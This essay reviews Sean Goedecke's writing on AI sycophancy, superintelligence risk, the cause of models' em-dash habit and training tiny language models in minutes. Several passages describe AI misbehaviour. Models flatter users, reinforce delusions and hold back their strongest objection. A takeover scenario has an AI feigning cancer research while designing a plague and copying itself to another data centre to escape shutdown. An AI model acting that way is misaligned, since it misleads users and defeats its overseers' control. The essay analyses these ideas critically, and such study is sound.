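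Goedecke considers memory mostly harmless, but thinks it can make flattery much worse for users who are already losing touch with reality. OpenAI's lack of evidence for a broad effect doesn't rule this out, because a severe effect on one user in a thousand would barely change an average. Memory could plausibly make flattery worse by carrying a delusion into a new conversation as a fact about the user, whereas a model that starts fresh may cast doubt on a delusion it encouraged the day before.

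Some users became attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, they protested under #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, by its own count, only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. The protest supports Goedecke's suspicion that many people liked the flattery. The removal fits less well with his view that OpenAI's incentives would lead it to keep flattering users, although by then few users of the model remained and the bad publicity was considerable.

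### Objections that are easy to answer

The #keep4o protesters complained that newer models flattered them less. In *Advanced AI sycophancy* (2026), Goedecke suggests that those models may have become better at flattering a different audience, the "smart, neurotic information workers" who find open praise distasteful. He counts himself among them and says praise from a model makes his skin crawl.

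He thinks the way to flatter such people is to disagree with them without making them feel stupid. The model raises an objection that sounds serious but that the user can answer by clarifying the idea a little, so the user feels like someone who welcomes rigorous criticism. If the objection were devastating, the user would at best agree resentfully and at worst decide that the model was a rude idiot.

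His evidence comes from editing his blog. He has a draft that argues from A to B to C, and the model suggests putting B first. He makes the change and shows the new draft to a fresh session of the same model, which has no record of the earlier advice. Sometimes it praises the draft but suggests the order A, B, C, and he could repeat this forever. Goedecke takes this as a sign that the model picks superficial criticism that he can either happily accept or smugly ignore.

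A duller explanation is that someone who shows a model a draft is asking for suggestions, and a model trained to be helpful will find some. If the two orders are about equally good, the only change it can suggest to the order is to switch to the other one. On either explanation, the reversal shows that the advice didn't rest on a stable judgement of which order was better.

A test could show whether the model is flattering the user or only filling a request for suggestions. Researchers would plant one serious flaw, such as a step that doesn't follow, and one trivial flaw in each of a set of essays. They would tell the model in some sessions that the user wrote the essay, and in others that a stranger did. They would also vary whether they asked the model for suggestions or told it that "no changes" was an acceptable answer. If the model is only filling a request, the pointless suggestions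 should mostly disappear when it is allowed to make none, and it shouldn't matter who wrote the essay. If it is flattering the user, it should mention the serious flaw less often when the user is the author, while still pointing out the trivial one.

Without some such test, no answer could count against the charge of sycophancy, since both praise and disagreement can be sycophantic. The test should be whether the model's objections match the real faults in the work. Goedecke is right that a benchmark built to catch GPT-4o's kind of flattery, such as encouraging delusions or always taking the user's side, could miss a model that withholds its best objection.

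He also wonders whether this explains who gets mathematical breakthroughs out of AI. He thinks the people who succeed either tell the model to think hard and find a breakthrough, which gives it no personality to flatter, or are already so brilliant, like the mathematician Terence Tao, that only a brilliant objection would please them. Ordinary users get feedback pitched at their level. This is speculation, and a simpler explanation for the experts' success is that they ask better questions and notice when an answer is wrong.

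### Superintelligence

Goedecke has worried much more about companies using AI to exploit people than about AI escaping human control. In his 2025 post on AI companions, he wrote that he saw no need to regulate AI *research* to stop a runaway superintelligence from taking over the world.

He discussed that danger in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* (2026), after a researcher leaving Anthropic wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The researcher was almost certainly Jacob Coxon, whose warning spread well beyond the technology press. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of alignment quickly agreed that AI could kill us all, but wanted more information and evidence from Coxon.

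Goedecke's main point is that researchers who warn about AI mean what they say, though many people assumed that this one was promoting regulation, himself or AI companies' share prices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential early writer on the subject, has published papers since at least 2008 arguing that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, long before there were AI share prices to promote. The researchers are concerned with alignment, which means building AI that shares human values. An AI without those values might kill people because they were in its way, or as a side effect of something else, as builders pave over an anthill to make a road.

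Goedecke considers an engineered disease the most plausible method, partly because companies are setting up automated laboratories in the hope of medical breakthroughs. He ranks nuclear war second. He doesn't believe that someone would just turn the AI off, because an AI able to design a plague could also pretend to be curing cancer, or copy itself to another data centre. He thinks that anyone who replies that governments would take over the AI companies first has already conceded how dangerous the technology is.

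He also explains why people who believe this keep building AI. Many of them think humanity needs an aligned superintelligence to survive in the long run, an idea he had discussed in *Help peer*. Many also expect the first AI that can improve itself to get ahead so quickly that its makers could stop everyone else. On that view, a researcher who thinks someone will build it anyway may feel obliged to build it first.

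Goedecke is conflicted. He thinks the behaviour of current AI agents vindicates many of the early worries, but he also finds LLMs much more human-like than the alien minds in the old scenarios, and the whole idea "too silly to credit". When a strong intuition conflicts with a convincing argument, he goes with the intuition. That is a reasonable defence against clever arguments in general, but it is weak here because people's sense of what is silly comes from experience, and nobody has experience of machines cleverer than themselves. Setting the danger aside on instinct is also in tension with the thesis of a post he published later in 2026, *Reliably aligning LLMs is impossible in principle*.

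His argument for regulating companions also applies to AI research more than he has acknowledged. He wanted governments to step in because each company would follow the others into a harmful market. As he describes the race to superintelligence, each company likewise builds a technology it considers dangerous for fear that another will build it first. If the danger is real, his argument supports regulating that race too, and his only ground for resisting this conclusion is his intuition that the danger is too silly to believe.

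## How did he explain AI's em-dashes, and what did he learn by training a model in five minutes?

Goedecke has also tried to trace other habits of language models to their training. By 2025, the em-dash, the long dash (—) that sets off part of a sentence, had become the best-known sign of AI writing. Some people who liked the mark stopped using it for fear of being mistaken for a machine, and ChatGPT users complained that the model kept using it after they told it to stop. In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke thought it odd that nobody seemed to know the cause. He considered explanations based on how models produce text, what human raters like, and what the models have read.

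### The explanations he rejected

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and cannot go back to revise. Some people think this favours the dash, because almost anything can follow one. Goedecke replied that other punctuation marks are about as flexible. He also pointed out that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when it launched in November 2022, did not overuse dashes, even though it also wrote one token at a time.

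Lamba's *The Optionality Trap* has since made the idea testable. After "The policy has three components", a list is coming and a colon fits. After "The policy has been debated for years", the sentence could go anywhere, and a dash suits most of the possibilities. If Lamba is right, models should overuse dashes, compared with human writers, most after openings like the second. Lamba offers no measurements yet. Even if the prediction holds, it would do more to explain where a model puts its dashes than why GPT-4o used so many more of them than GPT-3.5.

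Another theory is that dashes save tokens. *A fine line* (Lumley, 2025) summarises an analysis by Maria Sukhareva, who combined this theory with the idea that newer models were trained on more old books. She asked models to reword sentences containing dashes, and the new versions were longer. Goedecke objected that rewording may lengthen any sentence, so the experiment needs a comparison with sentences without dashes. A comma is often just as short, and a model under pressure to be brief could simply waffle less.

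He spent more time on the people who rate answers for RLHF. OpenAI had hired raters in Kenya and Nigeria, and the usual explanation for ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" is that the word is more common in African English. Goedecke wondered whether the same was true of dashes. In a dataset of Nigerian English, em-dashes came to 0.022% of the word count. A study of English punctuation that he quotes puts the rate of dashes in general English at between 0.25% and 0.275%, more than ten times as high, so he dropped the idea.

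His check is weaker than that gap suggests. Most keyboards have no em-dash key, and people often type a hyphen instead, which a count of em-dashes would miss. Raters may also like a mark they seldom type. Still, the figures don't support the dialect theory. Goedecke left open the simpler possibility that raters prefer answers with em-dashes because those answers sound conversational.

### Old books

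Goedecke thinks models use so many em-dashes because they learned from an unusual selection of human writing. If they used dashes only as people normally do, he reasons, nobody would notice. Court filings show that Anthropic began scanning print books in February 2024, and he assumes OpenAI did something similar. He guesses that AI companies had previously relied on web pages and pirated books, which tend to be recent because people pirate what they want to read. The scanned books would be older and contain more dashes, since the punctuation study found that use of the dash peaked in 1860, at about 0.35%.

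This theory can't easily explain the size of the change. At their peak, dashes were 27% to 40% more common than in recent English (0.35%, compared with 0.25% to 0.275%). Goedecke puts the difference at about 30%, but he also reports that GPT-4o used about ten times as many dashes as GPT-3.5. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o only on books from 1860, and the model had copied their punctuation perfectly, it would have used at most 1.4 times as many dashes as a model trained on recent English. If those books made up a fifth of the training text and the rest had a rate of 0.25%, the average would be 0.27%, a rise of only 8%.

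Famous novels do not account for the gap. According to *The Em Dash*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible on which Goedecke appeared, *Jane Eyre* has one dash for every 90 words, a rate of 1.1%. That is about four times the rate in recent English, but few books use dashes that often.

Moving from web pages to edited prose of any age could matter more. Pew Research Center counted em-dashes in a sample of English-language web pages and found 5.79 per 10,000 words in January 2023, or about 0.06%. In the punctuation study, the rate is more than four times as high for general English and about six times as high for English from 1860. Even so, switching entirely from web pages to Victorian books would raise the rate less than tenfold, and according to Goedecke, GPT-3.5's training data already included many pirated books.

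The timing is also tight, because OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, three months after Anthropic began scanning books. OpenAI would probably have had to start scanning before Anthropic did. Goedecke worries instead that OpenAI may already have been scanning books before GPT-3.5, in which case those books can't explain the change. He also concedes that the scanned books may not have been older than the books used earlier, because so many old books are out of copyright and freely available. And he is puzzled that a model that learned its punctuation from nineteenth-century books doesn't write more like *Moby-Dick*. In the post he still thinks he is "probably right", but on the podcast he called the theory "pure speculation".

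Newer models have also learned from text written by older ones, which could keep the em-dash habit going. Pew's figures suggest that the habit did not start this way. The rate of em-dashes on web pages was 4.58 per 10,000 words in July 2024, lower than at the beginning of 2023, and reached 11.19 only in January 2026.

Readers suggested that various accidents of typography could explain AI's em-dashes. The head of Medium suggested that the publishing site, a source of training text, contributed by automatically turning two hyphens into an em-dash. Goedecke answered that this could explain why a model uses an em-dash instead of a hyphen, but not why it interrupts its sentences so often.

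### How much depends on later training

Freeburg (2026) gives the most detailed count in *The Last Fingerprint*, which asked twelve models from five companies to write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. Together with the other figures, the results show how much models differ.

| Text | Em-dashes per 1,000 words | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, January 2023 | 0.58 | Pew Research Center |
| General English, recent decades | 2.5–2.75 | Study quoted by Goedecke |
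| Eight published essays | 3.23 | Freeburg |
| English around 1860 | 3.5 | Study quoted by Goedecke |
| *Moby-Dick* | 7.8 | 99% Invisible |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0 | Freeburg |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | Freeburg |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | Freeburg |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | Freeburg |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | Freeburg |

GPT-4o uses em-dashes only slightly more often than the published essays. If it used ten times as many as GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 used about 0.4 per 1,000 words, far fewer than most edited prose. Part of the increase may therefore be a return to a normal rate, although the tenfold figure and Freeburg's count come from different tests. GPT-4.1 uses them at more than three times the rate of the essays, which is harder to explain by its training data.

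Freeburg's own theory is that dashes come from markdown, the plain-text symbols that programmers use for headings, lists and bold type. Models are trained on a great deal of markdown, in which dashes of various kinds mark boundaries, and Freeburg thinks this leads them to use dashes in ordinary prose too. When Freeburg told the models to avoid markdown, the headings and lists almost disappeared. GPT-4.1 still used 9.10 dashes per 1,000 words, and in a further test it used 3.86 even when told not to use any. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 9.09 to 0.19 when told only to avoid markdown.

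These results don't settle much about the markdown theory, because it is consistent with both Claude, which behaved as if dashes were a kind of formatting, and GPT-4.1, which did not. Freeburg admits that the theory is hard to test, since later training could explain a high rate of dashes by strengthening the habit or a low rate by suppressing it. Freeburg also thinks Goedecke's account is compatible with the theory, as old books could have contributed to the same tendency.

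The differences between companies are more informative, because their models learned from broadly similar text, yet Meta's used no dashes and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used more than ten per 1,000 words. Freeburg also tested a small Llama model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Its rate fell from 0.49 dashes per 1,000 words, close to Pew's rate for the web, to zero. The 0.49 figure rests on only four dashes, but it fits the idea that a model starts near the rate of the text it first learned from and later training raises or lowers it. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) likewise found that, across 13 models, dashes fell to 18.4% of the baseline rate. Overuse is therefore specific to particular models, which counts against any theory based only on how LLMs produce text.

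Asked about the dashes on Theo Von's podcast, Altman said that "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes", and that he thought there were now too many. Goedecke mentions the interview and says it would "kind of" fit the theory that raters liked dashes and training then amplified the preference, though he did not know how anyone could prove that theory. Altman's offhand remark may be incomplete, but he was in a position to know, and the only evidence that OpenAI used scanned books is an analogy with Anthropic.

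OpenAI has since documented how such a preference can spread. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's investigation into why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward for playful language, and in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, that reward scored answers with these creatures higher than answers without them. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, and the company found examples containing these creatures in the data used to train a later model. Goedecke had suggested this sort of vicious cycle for dashes. It can make a small preference grow, which a fixed share of old books in the training data cannot do.

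By late 2026 the em-dash was no longer a reliable sign of AI. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, compared articles by people and models on the same topics and found that GPT-6 Astra used em-dashes 88% less often than people had before ChatGPT. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that Anthropic's model used 0.015 per 1,000 words, compared with 2.92 for its predecessor, Opus 5. The companies haven't said what they changed. Goedecke had thought the habit was so hard to remove because models had learned English from old books. The large drop between the two Opus versions shows that training on such books doesn't make the habit permanent, though it doesn't show where the habit came from.

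The cause is still in dispute. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints, suggests that models may have picked up the em-dash from heavily edited prose, from rewards for setting ideas off clearly, or from both. The rewards probably had more effect, given Altman's remark and the differences between companies. Edited prose, old or new, may have started the habit, which later training strengthened.

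### Training a model in five minutes

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-4o without the old books to see whether the dashes go away, but a programmer can change the training text of a very small model and see the result within minutes. In August 2025, in *What's the strongest AI model you can train on a laptop*, Goedecke asked how strong a model he could train in five minutes on a 2024 MacBook Pro with an M4 chip and 24 GB of memory. He called the question silly, since anyone who can afford the laptop can afford to rent a far more powerful chip for half an hour.

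He compared his models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing evenly among four possibilities each time. A perfect model would score 1. Scores are comparable only on the same text, divided into tokens the same way.

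Time was the main constraint, because a model with more parameters (weights) takes longer to process each token. A model with a billion parameters would get through only a few thousand tokens in five minutes. One with 10,000 parameters stopped improving after thirty seconds and wrote gibberish. The usual tricks for speeding up training made little difference or made things worse, because the laptop spent most of the lost time sending its graphics processor one small job after another. He advised keeping the model as small as possible.

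He first trained the model on Simple English Wikipedia. In five minutes it learned to write grammatical sentences in the form of an encyclopaedia, but that was far too little time to learn the facts. It wrote that "Paris, France is a city in North Carolina", and nearly every sentence put one made-up place inside another.

TinyStories, a collection of AI-generated one-paragraph stories at the reading level of a four-year-old, worked much better. The stories have simple words, few names and clear causes and effects. Most of Goedecke's models were transformers, the design behind ChatGPT. He also tried an older design called an LSTM, which did slightly worse, and diffusion models, which start from scrambled text and try to clean it up. The diffusion models produced only random words, while the transformers and the LSTM were producing plausible grammar within a minute.

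The best model was a transformer with about 1.8 million parameters, trained on about 20 million tokens of TinyStories. It reached a perplexity of about 9.6. Its sample story, in which a boy called Tim finds a red ball and shows it to his friend Jane, is coherent except where Jane says "Look at my bag! I need it!"

### Checking the scaling rule

Goedecke compared his results with a rule from the Chinchilla paper, DeepMind's 2022 study of how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training text. The rule says that the best number of parameters is about one-twentieth of the number of training tokens. His one-million-parameter model handled 100,000 tokens a second:

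100,000 tokens × 300 seconds = 30 million tokens

30 million ÷ 20 = 1.5 million parameters

So by the rule, the model should be slightly larger. But a model with 2.6 million parameters was much too large. It processed only 56,000 tokens a second, or 16.8 million in five minutes, which by the rule is the right amount for 0.84 million parameters. Goedecke put the ideal size between 1 million and 1.5 million parameters, and a straight line between his two measurements gives about 1.35 million.

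He was pleased to see a well-known scaling law hold on a laptop, but the match is rough. His best model saw 20 million tokens, so by the law it should have had 1 million parameters instead of 1.8 million. One reason may be that making his model 2.6 times larger slowed it only by a factor of about 1.8, less than the law assumes, which favours larger models. DeepMind derived the law from models dozens to thousands of times bigger, so coming within a factor of two is still respectable.

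### Handing the research to Codex

In *GPT-5-Codex is a better AI researcher than me* (October 2025), Goedecke describes giving the same problem to OpenAI's coding agent. He pointed Codex at his files and told it to "continue the research". Codex would change the training program, do three or four runs in about twenty minutes and suggest two or three things to try next. Goedecke usually picked one, but occasionally proposed his own idea. He did this on and off for four or five days and called it "vibe research", because he had only a broad sense of what the agent was trying.

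Codex began with n-gram models, which take seconds to build and predict the next token from what usually followed the last few tokens in the training text. The best of the 19 models used sequences of four tokens and scored 18.5, far worse than his transformer. The n-gram model's output had coherent fragments but no story, because it could not use anything more than a few words back.

The best of the next fifty or so transformers scored 8.53, against 9.6 for the one Goedecke had built himself. He doubted that its design was really better, because training starts from random numbers, which can give two runs of the same design quite different scores. He was seeing improvements of about one point from luck alone, which is nearly the whole difference. Choosing the best of fifty runs makes the winner look better than it is, as private testing can on Chatbot Arena.

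Codex got the lowest perplexity, 7.38, by following a suggestion from GPT-5-Pro. It combined the transformer's predictions with those of three other components: an n-gram model, one that looked up similar passages, and one that made recently used words more likely to appear again. But the stories got worse. They repeated words ("his his ball"), and a boy was too big to climb a tree and then, in the next sentence, too small.

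Goedecke concluded that he had focused too much on lowering perplexity. Perplexity may have been a poor guide because the test has the model predict each token of a real story from the correct preceding text. Children's stories repeat names and objects, so making recent words more likely improves the predictions. But when the model writes its own story, it continues from its own output, where one unnecessary "his" makes another more likely. The test never exposes the model to that kind of mistake. Goedecke considered scoring grammar and repetition separately, but ended up asking Codex to judge the stories.

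The best stories came from using an n-gram model as a teacher. Codex built one in about ten seconds. For the first 200 steps of training, Codex pushed the transformer towards the n-gram model's predictions, then trained it on the stories as usual. Goedecke thinks a transformer spends perhaps the first two minutes learning to form grammatical sentences. The n-gram model already has rough grammar, so copying it leaves more of the five minutes for learning how stories go. The resulting model wrote a story about a rabbit named Ben who loses a toy, finds it and learns a moral, though the story includes the confused line "Ben wanted to help Ben find his toy".

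He gives no perplexity for this model, so the claim that it was his best rests on his reading of its stories. Suspecting another lucky run, he compared about forty stories from models trained with and without the teacher and found that the taught model was better. But forty stories from one trained model would show only that this model wrote well. To rule out a lucky start, he would need to train several models each way and judge their stories without knowing which method had produced them. He doesn't say he did this.

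The post's title also somewhat overstates Codex's role. The agent started from Goedecke's earlier work and had days of runs to improve on it, and he still chose most of the directions. ChatGPT and Copilot had also given him some help with the code for his first attempt. The five-minute limit suited an agent unusually well because each idea produced a result almost at once. Goedecke did not think the exercise made him a real AI researcher, and he expected a real one to get much more out of the tool. He had not studied the n-gram techniques in any depth, which he called "vibe research".
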